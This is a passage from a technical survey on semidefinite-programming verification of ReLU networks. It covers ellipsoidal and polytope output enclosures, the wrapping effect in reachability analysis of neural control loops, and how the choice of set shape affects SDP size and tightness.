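| (1, 0) | (0.414, 0.910) | 0.604 |
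| (0, 1) | (0.414, −0.910) | 0.604 |

Both conditions hold, up to rounding, and the weights add up to 2. Suppose another ellipse ‖Bp + d‖ ≤ 1 contains these four points. The weighted sum of ‖Bpᵢ + d‖² is at most 2. By John's conditions, this sum equals tr(B²) + 2‖d‖², so tr(B²) ≤ 2 and det B ≤ 1. The other ellipse therefore has at least the area of the unit disc.

### What the SDP certifies

With the disc constraint and the basic ReLU constraints, the smallest ellipse the SDP can certify is the unit disc, which has area 3.142. The previous section gave the certificate for this disc, 1 − y₁² − y₂² ≥ 0.

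To see why, take any p of length 1 and mix two equally likely cases, one with x = y = p and the other with x = y = −p. The second case is impossible when p has a positive entry, since a ReLU never returns a negative number. But the relaxation only sees averages:

- ⟨x⟩ and ⟨y⟩ are both zero, so ⟨yᵢ⟩ ≥ 0 and ⟨yᵢ⟩ ≥ ⟨xᵢ⟩ hold.
- Since x = y in both cases, ⟨yᵢ²⟩ = ⟨xᵢyᵢ⟩.
- The average of ‖x‖² is 1, which the disc constraint permits.

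Any ellipse the SDP certifies must satisfy ⟨‖Ay + b‖²⟩ ≤ 1 for this moment matrix, and the average equals ‖Ap‖² + ‖b‖². So ‖Ap‖ ≤ 1 for every p of length 1. The eigenvalues of A are therefore at most 1, so the area π/det A is at least π.

In effect, the SDP encloses the quarter disc together with its mirror image through the origin. The unit disc is also the smallest origin-centered ellipse that contains the quarter disc, so leaving the center free does not make the SDP's ellipse any smaller in this example.

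The repeated-activation constraints, which link pairs of neurons, do not help. They require

(y₁ − y₂)² ≤ (y₁ − y₂)(x₁ − x₂),

and when x = y the two sides are equal.

Local bounds do help. Each pre-activation lies in [−1, 1], so each output lies in [0, 1], and yᵢ(1 − yᵢ) ≥ 0. Adding the two inequalities gives

y₁(1 − y₁) + y₂(1 − y₂) = ½ − (y₁ − ½)² − (y₂ − ½)² ≥ 0.

This is a disc with radius 1/√2 and area π/2, about 1.571, which is half the previous area.

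The SDP can't improve on this disc without further constraints. Let the output y be each corner of the unit square with probability ¼, and let x = y each time. The corner (1, 1) lies outside the input disc, but the average of ‖x‖² over the four corners is exactly 1, and the SDP uses the input constraint only in a way that also holds on average. Any ellipsoid ‖Ay + b‖ ≤ 1 that it certifies must therefore have an average ‖Ay + b‖² of at most 1. This average is at least tr(A²)/4, so tr(A²) ≤ 4 and det A ≤ 2, which the disc already attains.

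This moment matrix violates the constraint ‖⟨yᵢx⟩‖ ≤ ⟨yᵢ⟩ from the section on ellipsoidal inputs, which is obtained by multiplying the disc's tangent-line inequalities by a neuron's output. The vector ⟨y₁x⟩ = (½, ¼) has length 0.559, while ⟨y₁⟩ is 0.5. This moment matrix is the only one that requires an area of 1.571, so adding the constraint would make the ellipse strictly smaller.

### Why the linear bounds were exact

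The SDP's linear bounds on the same two neurons have no gap in any direction, even without local bounds. A linear bound depends only on the average output ⟨y⟩. In the mixture of p and −p, that average is the origin, which is an output the network produces. An ellipsoid also depends on the averages of squares and products, which the mixture inflates.

For a single neuron with inputs in [−1, 1], two linear bounds give the exact output interval [0, 1], whereas the one-dimensional ellipsoid from the basic constraints is the larger interval [−1, 1].

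When there are few outputs, we can get a better ellipse by using the linear bounds first. The five directions of the previous section give a polygon with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0.414), (0.414, 1) and (0, 1). An ellipse contains the polygon if it contains these corners vᵢ, so finding the smallest ellipse around the polygon requires only five constraints, ‖Avᵢ + b‖ ≤ 1, and no relaxation. This ellipse has area 1.271, only 4% more than the true minimum.

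| Ellipse around the outputs of the two neurons | Area |
|---|---|
| Smallest that exists | 1.220 |
| Smallest around the five-sided polygon | 1.271 |
| SDP with local bounds | 1.571 |
| SDP with basic ReLU constraints | 3.142 |

The two-step method does not scale well, because a polytope can have far more corners than sides. With 20 outputs, even a box has over a million corners.

### Trace instead of volume

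Volume is a poor measure of size for some purposes. An ellipse with semi-axes of 10 and 0.01 has a tenth of the unit disc's area, but it allows an output to be ten units from the center, so a user who cares about the largest deviation would prefer the disc.

The trace of the shape matrix V, the sum of the squared half-lengths, penalizes long axes. One can also minimize the sum of the half-lengths, tr(A⁻¹), by adding the LMI [A I; I T] ⪰ 0 and minimizing tr T. For the quarter disc, minimizing tr V instead of volume makes little difference. The half-lengths are about 0.53 and 0.75 instead of 0.50 and 0.78, and the area is 1.25. Unlike volume, the trace depends on the units of each output, so the user has to scale the outputs sensibly first.

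The trace is also convenient in calculations by hand. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) uses it to add random disturbances to the predictions of a learned model. Suppose two ellipsoids centered at the origin have shape matrices V₁ and V₂. For every β > 0, the ellipsoid with shape matrix

(1 + 1/β)V₁ + (1 + β)V₂

contains every sum of a point from the first and a point from the second. The trace is smallest at β = √(tr V₁/tr V₂). Minimizing the volume over β has no such simple formula in general.

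An ellipsoid's purpose can also suggest an objective. *Improved Leverage Score Sampling for Constrained Active Linear Regression*, a 2026 paper on choosing which data points to label, aims to reduce the total leverage score, which measures the data points' influence on a fitted model. For a finite set of points, the best ellipsoid for this purpose minimizes a trace expression, and a Schur complement again makes the problem an SDP. For more general sets, the paper suggests the minimum-volume ellipsoid as a possible heuristic.

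### Fixing the shape

We can also choose the shape matrix V₀ beforehand and let the solver find only the center c and the scale s:

(y − c)ᵀV₀⁻¹(y − c) ≤ s.

Expanding this and setting t = s − cᵀV₀⁻¹c makes the matrix S linear in c and t. The objective s = t + cᵀV₀⁻¹c is convex quadratic, and the output set has only n + 1 unknowns. The shape could come from the covariance of sampled outputs, much as samples supplied facet directions in the previous section.

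With V₀ = I, the ellipsoid is a ball. The smallest ball containing the quarter disc is the disc of area 1.571 that the SDP gave with local bounds, so the SDP has no gap for this shape.

A ball fits badly when the outputs stretch much further in one direction than in another. Chiu and colleagues give the example of a layer with weights W = [0.5 0.5; 1.5 −0.5] acting on the unit disc. Its pre-activations fill a tilted ellipse with half-lengths 1.618 and 0.618 and area 3.14. The smallest disc around that ellipse has area 8.22, while the smallest enclosing ellipse with axes parallel to the coordinate axes has area 5.08.

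### Flat output sets

If all the outputs lie on a line or plane of lower dimension than the output space, the smallest ellipsoid has volume zero and the SDP has no optimal solution. For example, if both outputs of a network are copies of the same neuron, then y₁ = y₂ and the outputs lie on a line segment. An ellipse of any fixed length that contains this segment can be made thin enough to bring its area arbitrarily close to zero. The solver therefore keeps increasing det A, and the objective does not keep the ellipse short.

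This always happens when the last layer has more outputs than neurons feeding into it, or more generally when the rows of Wₘ are linearly dependent. To fix it, let the columns of U be an orthonormal basis for the range of Wₘ, and write y = bₘ + Uu. The SDP can then be solved for an ellipsoid in u, which has fewer coordinates than y. Local bounds may also show that some neurons are always inactive, and removing those neurons first can reveal more directions in which the output set is flat.

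If the set is only nearly flat, the constraint A ⪯ κI keeps every half-length at 1/κ or more. Minimizing the trace of V instead of the volume is not enough, because A still grows without limit in the flat directions even though the trace stays finite.

### Ellipsoids for equilibrium networks

Chen, Magron and colleagues (2021), in *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification*, tested the output ellipsoid on image classifiers. They used equilibrium networks, which have a single hidden layer that takes its own output as an input:

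z = ReLU(Wz + Ux + u), F(x) = Cz + c.

To evaluate the network, we have to solve the first equation for z. In a monotone equilibrium network, a condition on W guarantees exactly one solution for every x.

For the verifier, little changes. The pre-activation Wz + Ux + u is still linear in x and z, so the three ReLU constraints apply as before, with

E_mid = [U W u; 0 I 0; 0 0 1].

The SDP has the same log-determinant objective and needs variables for only one hidden layer.

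They also describe a hierarchy that can tighten the ellipsoid. So far every multiplier has been a number. At order d of the hierarchy, the multiplier on an inequality is a sum-of-squares polynomial, and its allowed degree rises with d. Order 1 is the SDP of this section. Each higher order includes the certificates of the order below, so raising the order never increases the ellipsoid's volume.

In the two-neuron example, order 2 already excludes the mixture of p and −p. It requires y₁ times any square of a linear expression to have a nonnegative average, which makes the matrix

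[⟨y₁⟩ ⟨y₁²⟩; ⟨y₁²⟩ ⟨y₁³⟩]

positive semidefinite. If ⟨y₁⟩ = 0, then ⟨y₁²⟩ must be zero too, as it should be for a quantity that is never negative. The mixture has ⟨y₁⟩ = 0 but ⟨y₁²⟩ = p₁², so order 2 allows it only if p₁ = 0, and the same argument for y₂ requires p₂ = 0.

The experiments used only order 1. The network had 784 inputs, 87 hidden neurons and ten outputs, and the test set was the first 100 images of a standard collection of handwritten digits. Chen and colleagues compared three certificates. The first directly bounds each wrong digit's score minus the correct digit's score, with up to nine SDPs per image. The second computes one ellipsoid around all ten scores, then uses a formula to maximize the same differences over it. The third uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the outputs can change as the input changes.

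| Allowed change to the image | Direct linear bounds | Ellipsoid | Lipschitz constant | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length 0.1 | 99% | 99% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.01 per pixel | 99% | 92% | 24% | 99% |
| 0.05 per pixel | 24% | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| 0.1 per pixel | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15% |

Computing the ellipsoid took about 500 seconds per image, compared with about 1,350 for the direct bounds. Computing the Lipschitz constant took 1,500 seconds, but the same constant applied to every image.

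The ellipsoid saves time because one SDP covers all nine comparisons, but it can't certify an image that the direct bounds miss if both use the same constraints. Suppose the ellipsoid implies cᵀy ≤ d. By the S-lemma, there is a number μ ≥ 0 for which

2(d − cᵀy) = μ(1 − ‖Ay + b‖²) + squares.

The SDP's solution expresses 1 − ‖Ay + b‖² as a sum of squares plus the constraints times their multipliers. Substituting this expression gives a certificate for cᵀy ≤ d that the direct SDP could also have found. At a perturbation of 0.05 per pixel, the direct SDP verified 24 more images out of 100 than the ellipsoid method.

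For the first test image, a 7, the plots show the ellipsoid's projection onto the scores for 7 and 3. When the change to the image has Euclidean length at most 0.1, the whole projection lies where 7 scores higher than 3. When each pixel can change by up to 0.1, the projection crosses the line where the two scores are equal. Any tighter enclosure would cross it too, because an attack found images within this range that the network misclassifies.

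At order 1, the matrix for the inputs, neurons and constant has 872 rows. At order 2, it would have one row for each product of up to two of the 871 variables, or 380,628 rows. Chen and colleagues say their solver can handle at most about 5,000 rows, so they could not measure how much a higher order would shrink the ellipsoid for this network.

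## Using one enclosure as the next input set

An enclosure of a network's outputs is often the input set for another calculation. In a control loop, the states a system can reach at one time step are the possible starting states for the next. In a deep network, one layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs.

An enclosure can be used directly as an input set. If S describes an ellipsoid as an output set, then P = −τS with τ ≥ 0 describes the same ellipsoid when it is used as an input set. For a polytope, the facet directions become H and the proven offsets become h.

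An enclosure usually contains points that the network never produces. The next calculation has to enclose the images of those points too, so the error can grow at every step. This growth is the wrapping effect, and Entesari and Fazlyab warn that it can quickly make bounds over long time horizons too loose to use.

### Ten rotations

Suppose the initial set is the square [−1, 1]² and each step rotates the plane by 45° about the origin. After one step, the true set is a diamond with corners on the axes at distance √2, so the smallest axis-aligned box around it has half-width √2. The second step rotates this whole box, including the corners outside the diamond, so the new box has half-width 2. Each step multiplies the half-width by √2, so after ten steps it is 32, even though the true set has turned through 450° and is the original square again.

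Every bound in this calculation is exact for the box it starts from, so all the error comes from using boxes. A disc avoids the problem because a rotation maps it to itself. The smallest disc around the starting square has radius √2, and it still has that radius after ten steps.

The octagonal template works here too, because a 45° rotation maps its eight directions onto one another. A 22.5° rotation does not, so the enclosure grows at each step. After ten such steps, a regular octagon is 2.2 times as wide as it was at the start, while a box is 14.5 times as wide.

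### A map that favors boxes

Now let each coordinate follow the rule x ↦ 2|x| − 1. A ReLU network can compute this with two neurons per coordinate, a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x), as 2a + 2b − 1. The rule maps [−1, 1] onto itself, so the square [−1, 1]² stays exact for any number of steps. The SDP can prove this from the box matrix. The lower limit follows from a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0, and the upper limit from

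2(1 − a − b) = (1 − x²) + 2a(x − a) + 2b(−x − b) + 2(a − x/2 − ½)² + 2(b + x/2 − ½)².

Ellipses fail badly on the same map because every ellipse around the square extends beyond it, and the rule doubles any excess, turning 1 + δ into 1 + 2δ. The smallest such ellipse is the disc of radius √2, with an excess of 0.414. After ten steps, an ellipse that contains all the images must reach at least 1 + 1,024 × 0.414, or about 425.

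A neural network alternates between weight matrices and ReLUs, and neither ellipsoids nor boxes are sure to keep their shape under both. A weight matrix maps an ellipsoid to another ellipsoid, but it can tilt a box so that its sides no longer line up with the axes. A ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so it maps a box to another box, but it can flatten part of an ellipsoid, and the result is then no longer an ellipsoid.

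### Passing ellipsoids from layer to layer

A user might pass enclosures through a network layer by layer to save computation, since an SDP for one layer is much smaller than an SDP for all of them. In 2019, Fazlyab and colleagues gave a condition for doing this with ellipsoids, which requires that no layer be wider than the one before it and that every weight matrix have full rank.

The condition keeps the ellipsoids from becoming flat. A layer with weights W and biases b maps an ellipsoid with center μ and shape matrix V to one with center Wμ + b and shape matrix WVWᵀ. If W has full rank and no more rows than columns, WVWᵀ is positive definite whenever V is. If the layer is wider than its input, WVWᵀ is singular, so the usual matrix P does not exist. For example, if V = 1 and one input feeds two neurons with weights of 1, WVWᵀ is the singular matrix [1 1; 1 1]. In such cases, Fazlyab and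 colleagues go back to a single matrix inequality for all the layers.

That fallback is not always necessary, because the change of variables for flat ellipsoids, x = x̄ + Lu, also works between layers. The ReLU may also bend a flat set so that it is no longer flat. For example, if x ranges over [−1, 1], the pre-activations (x, −x) lie on a line segment, but the ReLU outputs (a, b) form an L. The smallest ellipse around an L has positive area.

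If local bounds show that a neuron is always inactive, its output is always zero, so the set after the ReLU is flat even if the layer widths never increase. The user has to remove such neurons before computing the next ellipsoid.

### Balls around hidden layers

SDP-CROWN, the fast verifier of Chiu and colleagues, uses a simpler enclosure. It places a ball around each layer's pre-activations and derives linear bounds on the ReLUs from that ball. If the input ball has radius ρ, the ball at layer k has radius

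ρₖ = ‖Wₖ‖ · … · ‖W₁‖ · ρ,

where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. The ReLUs do not appear in the formula because a ReLU never moves two points farther apart.

The ball should be centered at the layer's pre-activation when the network runs on the center of the input ball. The formula printed in the paper multiplies the weight matrices without applying the ReLUs in between, which can misplace the ball if some neurons are inactive at the input ball's center.

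Chiu and colleagues analyze a small network that computes −|x₁ − x₂| on the disc of radius 1 around (1, 1). Bound propagation with boxes proves that the output is at least −2, while using balls gives a lower bound of −√2, which is the exact minimum.

A ball becomes a loose enclosure when the weights stretch some directions more than others. Suppose one layer has the weights [2 0; 0 ½] and the next has [½ 0; 0 2]. The two matrices cancel, so no two points end up farther apart than they started. But each matrix has spectral norm 2, so the radius of the ball quadruples. Twenty such layers would multiply the radius by about a million.

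Chiu and colleagues extend the method by replacing the balls with ellipsoids whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes. In this example, the half-lengths go from (1, 1) to (2, ½) and back to (1, 1), so the final enclosure is no larger than the first. A ReLU never increases the distance from the center in any coordinate, so the half-lengths remain valid after it and only the center moves. This can fail for a tilted ellipsoid. For example, a very thin ellipsoid centered at the origin with its long axis along (1, −1) contains points (t, −t) with t > 0, which the ReLU moves to (t, 0), far outside the ellipsoid.

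The rule for the half-lengths first computes how far each neuron's pre-activation can move from its center, which is the length of that neuron's row in W after scaling the columns by the previous half-lengths. It then multiplies these distances by the smallest common factor that makes the ellipsoid contain every possible pre-activation. For the previous section's layer, [0.5 0.5; 1.5 −0.5] acting on the unit disc, the distances are 0.707 and 1.581 and the factor is 1.203, so the half-lengths are 0.851 and 1.902.

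With n neurons, the common factor can range from 1 to √n, and it is large when many neurons have similar weights. Chiu and colleagues therefore also show how to intersect the ellipsoid with the box of individual neuron ranges, by adding for each neuron the linear cut that Batten and colleagues used. The certification rates that Chiu and colleagues report come from the version with balls.

### Polytopes around hidden layers

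Polytopes can describe how hidden neurons depend on one another. For example, if a and b come from the folding rule and the next layer computes ReLU(a + b − 1), the true output is always 0 because a + b = |x| ≤ 1. The box 0 ≤ a, b ≤ 1 allows a + b = 2, so it only gives an upper bound of 1 on the output. The smallest ellipse around the possible pairs (a, b) reaches a + b = 4/3, which gives an upper bound of ⅓. A polytope with the facet direction (1, 1) gives the exact answer, because the SDP proves a + b ≤ 1.

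The direction to use here is the next layer's weight vector. For a layer with many neurons, Khalife and colleagues use the right-singular vectors that correspond to the largest singular values of its weight matrix. These are the perpendicular directions in the space of the previous layer's outputs that the matrix stretches the most.

Their procedure moves through the network one hidden layer at a time:

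- For each facet direction, an SDP computes an offset that holds for the layer's outputs. The directions include ±eᵢ for every neuron, plus the chosen singular vectors.
- Two linear programs per neuron in the next layer then find the lowest and highest pre-activation over this polytope.
- The verifier keeps whichever is tighter, these limits or those from interval arithmetic, and removes neurons that turn out to be always inactive.

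The polytopes thus improve the local bounds, and the final SDP still starts from the original input set. To save time, Khalife and colleagues leave the constraints that link groups of neurons out of the SDPs for hidden layers and add them only at the output.

Khalife and colleagues tested the procedure on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have six hidden layers of 50 neurons, using 25 singular vectors per layer. The average range of a neuron was 39.3% narrower than with interval arithmetic in the fifth hidden layer and 61.9% narrower in the sixth. The average width of the first output's interval fell from 128 to 93, and the intervals for the other four outputs narrowed by similar proportions. When they gave the bounds to a different verifier, α-CROWN, its output intervals became about 33% narrower.

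The average solver time per direction rose from 0.03 seconds in the first layer to 14.2 seconds in the sixth. A layer of 50 neurons has at least 125 directions before any pruning, so the sixth layer alone could take half an hour if the SDPs ran one after another. Khalife and colleagues ran them in parallel. If the verifier later splits the input set, it can reuse the bounds, because they also hold for every part of the set.

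Adding the octagonal directions ±eᵢ ± eⱼ made the ranges in the deepest layer 96–98% narrower than those from interval arithmetic. Khalife and colleagues give no running time for this version. A layer of 50 neurons has 4,900 such directions, though pruning can remove many of them.

### Control loops and Reach-SDP

In a control loop with a neural controller f, the state changes from x to Ax + Bf(x) at each time step. Enclosing the states and the controller's outputs separately and then adding the two sets ignores the output's dependence on the state. For example, if x is a single variable in [−1, 1], the controller is f(x) = −x/2 and the next state is x + f(x), then the next state lies in [−½, ½]. Adding the separate ranges [−1, 1] and [−½, ½] gives [−1.5, 1.5]. After ten steps, the true half-width is about 0.001 and the computed one is about 58. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*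 (2021) compares several methods on a control system and reports large accumulated errors in the two that separate the network from the system.

Reach-SDP, the method of Hu and colleagues, avoids this error because its matrix S describes the next state as a function of both x and f(x). At each step, the method solves the verifier's matrix inequality and uses the resulting polytope or ellipsoid as the next input set.

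Real actuators have limits, so Hu and colleagues also clip the controller's output u to an interval from u_min to u_max. Two extra ReLU layers do this exactly:

v = u_min + ReLU(u − u_min),
clipped output = u_max − ReLU(u_max − v).

Hu and colleagues first tested their method on a double integrator, a system with a position and a velocity, controlled through its acceleration. The network had hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons and imitated a model predictive controller, which picks each action by optimizing a predicted trajectory. Starting from positions between 2.5 and 3 and velocities between −0.25 and 0.25, the system had to bring both variables within 0.25 of zero in six steps while staying within limits on position and velocity. Hu and colleagues enclosed the states in octagons whose sides had fixed directions, which took eight SDPs per step and 48 in total, and these enclosures proved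 that the system met the requirements.

The second test was a quadrotor with six state variables and a controller with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Hu and colleagues used ellipsoids and proved in ten steps of 0.1 seconds each that the quadrotor reaches its target region within its limits. This required one SDP per step, or ten in total. An octagonal template in six dimensions has 72 directions, so it would have needed 720. They report no volumes and did not run both shapes on the same system, so the tests do not show which shape accumulates less error.

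A faster relaxation can give tighter sets than a slower one if it splits the input set. On the double integrator, with a network of two hidden layers of five neurons, *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* reports sets five times as tight as Reach-SDP's in 1/150 of the time. Its method uses linear programs and splits the input set, while Reach-SDP treated the set as a whole. The comparison therefore gives little evidence about the two relaxations themselves, and splitting would tighten Reach-SDP's sets too.

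### Sets that map into themselves

Errors stop accumulating if an enclosure fits inside the input set it was computed from. Such an input set is called invariant. A system that starts in it stays there forever, so a certificate for one step covers every later step.

In their 2019 paper on safety verification, Fazlyab and colleagues verified an invariant box for a system whose controller was a neural network trained to approximate a model predictive controller. If every state variable starts between −0.65 and 0.65, they all stay in that range. Checking a box like this takes two matrix inequalities per state variable, one for each side.

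The right shape again depends on the system. If each step rotates the plane by 45° and shrinks it by 10%, every disc around the origin is invariant, but no axis-aligned box is invariant, because its width would have to grow by a factor of 0.9√2, about 1.27. Under the folding rule, the square [−1, 1]² is invariant, but no ellipse containing it is invariant.

### Several steps as one deeper network

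A verifier can also unroll the system, connecting several copies of the controller and treating them as one deep network instead of enclosing the states after every step. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) calls reachability analysis *concrete* when it handles one step at a time and *symbolic* when it handles several steps together. For the rotation, unrolling removes the wrapping effect completely, because ten rotations combine into a single linear map.

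*Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) notes that analyzing more steps together gives tighter bounds because it avoids an over-approximation at each step. The same reasoning applies to working backward from a target set to find the states that could lead to it. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) explains that each over-approximated set adds error to the set before it.

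Unrolling also lets the verifier start from the initial set, which often has a simpler shape than later enclosures. Entesari and Fazlyab unroll because their initial set is a box, which is easy to split. Their bounding method requires an ordinary layered network, so they carry the state x through each layer as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). An SDP does not need this step because later states are linear functions of the initial state and the neurons.

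The main obstacle to covering several steps with one SDP is its size. For the quadrotor, the vector ξ has 77 entries for one step and 707 for ten. If solving time grows with the cube of that number, which is the rate Chiu and colleagues give for SDP verifiers, one ten-step SDP takes nearly 80 times as long to solve as ten one-step SDPs.

An unrolled SDP can also give a looser bound than working one step at a time. For example, when the folding rule x ↦ 2|x| − 1 is applied twice, starting from [−1, 1], the step-by-step SDP gives an upper bound of 1 on the result. The unrolled SDP with only the basic ReLU constraints gives an upper bound of 2√5 − 1, or about 3.47.

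The cause is the same kind of mixture that enlarged the ellipse in the previous section. Here the mixture takes x = a = 1 and x = a = −1 with equal probability, and b = 0. The first step's output y is then 1 or −3, so the average of y² is 5, although the true y² never exceeds 1. When the verifier works one step at a time, it proves −1 ≤ y ≤ 1 and then gives the second step the constraint (1 − y)(1 + y) ≥ 0. The unrolled SDP implies both linear bounds on y but does not imply this product constraint.

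With ellipsoids, unrolling cannot make the bound worse if both methods use the same neuron constraints. This is because the second step uses the ellipsoid only through a single quadratic inequality with a multiplier, and the first step's certificate proves that inequality. Substituting the first certificate into the second therefore gives a certificate for the unrolled network. With boxes and other polytopes, the user can compute the enclosures first and add their product constraints to the unrolled SDP, which makes the bound at least as tight as either method alone. In the folding example, adding 1 − y² ≥ 0 restores the exact bound.

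A compromise is to unroll a few steps, enclose the result and start again. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) does this with sets made of small rectangular cells, and stops when the set becomes invariant or the time limit is reached. For ten rotations by 45°, enclosing the set in a box after every fifth step makes it grow 2-fold, while enclosing it after every step makes it grow 32-fold.

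*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) limits the size of the calculation in another way. It represents reachable sets by hybrid zonotopes, which are zonotopes with additional variables that can only be −1 or 1. This representation is exact, but it grows with the number of neurons that can be either active or inactive, which depends on the initial set, the network and the number of time steps. The user can cap how many of these neurons the method treats exactly, and the method relaxes the rest. If the cap is no smaller than the number of such neurons, the reachable set is still exact.

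## How the choice of shape changes problem size and tightness

The time needed to solve an SDP depends mainly on the number of rows in its matrix inequality and the number of unknowns. For a network with n inputs and N hidden neurons, the matrix inequality has n + N + 1 rows. The shape of the input set usually affects only the number of unknowns. The shape of the output set can affect both numbers, as well as how many SDPs must be solved.

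| Set | Description | Unknowns | Change in rows | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input box | one product per input | n | 0 | 784 unknowns for 784 pixels |
| | all products | 2n² − n | 0 | 1,228,528 unknowns for 784 pixels |
| Input polytope, m facets | facet products | up to m(m − 1)/2 | 0 | 4,950 unknowns for 100 facets |
| Input zonotope, g generators | box in λ | g | g − n | 783 fewer rows for a change in brightness |
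| Input ellipsoid | one inequality | 1 | 0 | 1 unknown in any dimension |
| Output polytope, m facets | one half-space per SDP | 1 in each of m SDPs | 0 | 200 SDPs for ten outputs, octagonal template |
| Output ellipsoid, q outputs | A and b | q(q + 3)/2 in one SDP | q | 65 unknowns and 10 rows for ten outputs |

The neurons also add unknowns. The basic ReLU constraints use three multipliers per neuron, and the constraints that link pairs of neurons use one per pair. A network with 384 neurons therefore has 1,152 multipliers for the basic constraints and 73,536 for the pairs. Fazlyab and colleagues say that linking every pair is infeasible even for medium-sized networks. They found most of the links redundant but could not tell in advance which ones would help.

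In each iteration, an interior-point solver typically forms a linear system with one equation per unknown. The matrix of that system would take about 12 terabytes for all the products of a 784-pixel box, compared with about 5 megabytes for one product per pixel.

### Timings by input dimension and width

Khalife and colleagues measured how the time depends on the network, using random networks with the smooth tanh activation, two outputs and the input box [−1, 1]ⁿ. Each time below is the total for four SDPs, which compute an upper and a lower bound for each output, averaged over 100 networks. They ran every test with two descriptions of tanh, one with nine multipliers per neuron and a looser one with two.

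| Inputs | Hidden layers | Neurons per layer | Rows | Time, nine multipliers | Time, two multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 16 | 43 | 0.59 s | 0.36 s |
| 40 | 2 | 16 | 73 | 1.65 s | 0.43 s |
| 10 | 6 | 16 | 107 | 3.66 s | 0.65 s |
| 40 | 6 | 16 | 137 | 6.29 s | 0.84 s |
| 10 | 2 | 64 | 139 | 10.82 s | 1.28 s |
| 40 | 2 | 64 | 169 | 17.67 s | 2.55 s |
| 10 | 6 | 64 | 395 | 300.8 s | 14.6 s |
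| 40 | 6 | 64 | 425 | 378.0 s | 17.6 s |

In the smallest network, quadrupling the number of inputs makes the SDPs take 2.8 times as long, while quadrupling the width of the layers makes them take 18 times as long. In the largest network, the 30 extra inputs increase the time by only about a quarter.

This is partly because widening the layers adds rows. But two of the networks have almost the same number of rows, 137 and 139, and the one with more neurons still takes 1.7 times as long. Each neuron adds nine multipliers and each input only one, so the slower network has about 1,160 multipliers and the other about 900. The last column also shows the effect of multipliers. With 395 rows, using two per neuron instead of nine cuts the time from 300.8 to 14.6 seconds.

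On networks like these, replacing the box with an ellipsoid would hardly reduce the problem size. With 40 inputs and 384 neurons, it would remove 39 of about 3,500 multipliers. Using all 3,160 pairwise products of the bounds of a 40-input box would nearly double the number of multipliers for the largest network and multiply it by about ten for the smallest network with 40 inputs.

Depth has a similar effect. In an earlier test by Fazlyab and colleagues, the input set was always a box with ten inputs, and the average time rose from 0.82 seconds with one hidden layer to 165 seconds with five.

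The shape of the output set matters more, because a polytope multiplies the total computation time by its number of facets. A single ellipsoid SDP takes longer than a single linear bound, but at most about three times as long in the tests on the equilibrium network.

### When inputs outnumber neurons

Image classifiers can be an exception, because the shape of the input set can change the size of the SDP considerably when inputs account for most of its rows. The equilibrium network has 784 inputs and 87 hidden neurons, so inputs account for 784 of the 872 rows.

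Suppose the inputs form a ball of radius ρ centered at x̄. The first layer uses x only through the product W₀x, so changing x in a direction perpendicular to every row of W₀ does not affect the output. Let the columns of U be an orthonormal basis for the space spanned by those rows, and write x = x̄ + Uu. The input set is now the ball ‖u‖ ≤ ρ, and u has at most as many entries as the first hidden layer has neurons. The SDP's bound does not change, because setting the perpendicular part of x − x̄ to zero only makes the ball constraint easier to satisfy.

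For the equilibrium network, this leaves 87 + 87 + 1 = 175 rows. If the solve time grows with the cube of the number of rows, the SDP solves about 120 times as fast. The same reduction works for any ellipsoid after a change of variables turns it into a ball. If the safety condition also involves x, then u must include the directions of x that appear in that condition.

A box's projection onto the same space is a zonotope with up to 784 generators in this example, so the SDP would still need that many input variables. Enclosing the box in a ball would give the smaller SDP, but some bounds would then grow by a factor of up to √n.

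### Splitting the matrix by layer

Large SDPs are easier to solve if most entries of the matrix are zero. An entry can be nonzero only if some constraint multiplies the two corresponding variables. A basic ReLU constraint multiplies a neuron's output by its pre-activation, which depends only on the previous layer. Each layer is therefore linked only to its neighbors and to the constant 1.

We can draw this pattern as a graph, with a node for each variable and an edge for each entry that may be nonzero. The graph is chordal if every cycle of four or more nodes has a shortcut, an edge between two nodes that are not neighbors on the cycle. A clique is a group of nodes that are all linked to one another. If the graph is chordal, the matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when it is a sum of positive semidefinite matrices, one for each largest possible clique. For example,

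[2 1 0; 1 2 1; 0 1 2] = [2 1 0; 1 1 0; 0 0 0] + [0 0 0; 0 1 1; 0 1 2].

The solver can then work with several small matrices instead of one large one, and the bound stays the same.

The input matrix P affects only the inputs and the constant, so boxes, polytopes, zonotopes and ellipsoids all preserve the links between layers. An output half-space or ellipsoid that involves only f(x) also preserves them. The extra rows for an output ellipsoid link only to the last hidden layer and the constant.

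A safe set that involves both x and f(x) links the first layer of variables to the last. *An Introduction to Neural Network Analysis via Semidefinite Programming*, a 2021 tutorial by Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, covers such conditions for control systems that must reach a target while avoiding unsafe states. Another such condition is ‖f(x)‖ ≤ κ‖x‖, which limits how much the network can amplify its input.

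With three or more hidden layers, the extra link creates a cycle with no shortcut. The following matrix has this pattern for one input x and three layers z₁, z₂ and z₃ of one neuron each, leaving out the constant:

[√2 1 0 −1; 1 √2 1 0; 0 1 √2 1; −1 0 1 √2].

The matrix is positive semidefinite, with eigenvalues 0 and 2√2. If it were a sum of positive semidefinite pieces, one for each link, every piece would have an off-diagonal entry of 1 or −1, so its two diagonal entries would add up to at least 2. The diagonal entries of all four pieces would then add up to at least 8, but those of the matrix add up to only 4√2, about 5.66. A verifier that splits the matrix along the original links would therefore miss some valid certificates.

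The remedy is to add a shortcut. If we allow a nonzero entry for x and z₂ in each piece, the matrix splits into one piece for x, z₁ and z₂ and another for x, z₂ and z₃:

[1/√2 1 1/√2; 1 √2 1; 1/√2 1 1/√2] and [1/√2 −1/√2 −1; −1/√2 1/√2 1; −1 1 √2].

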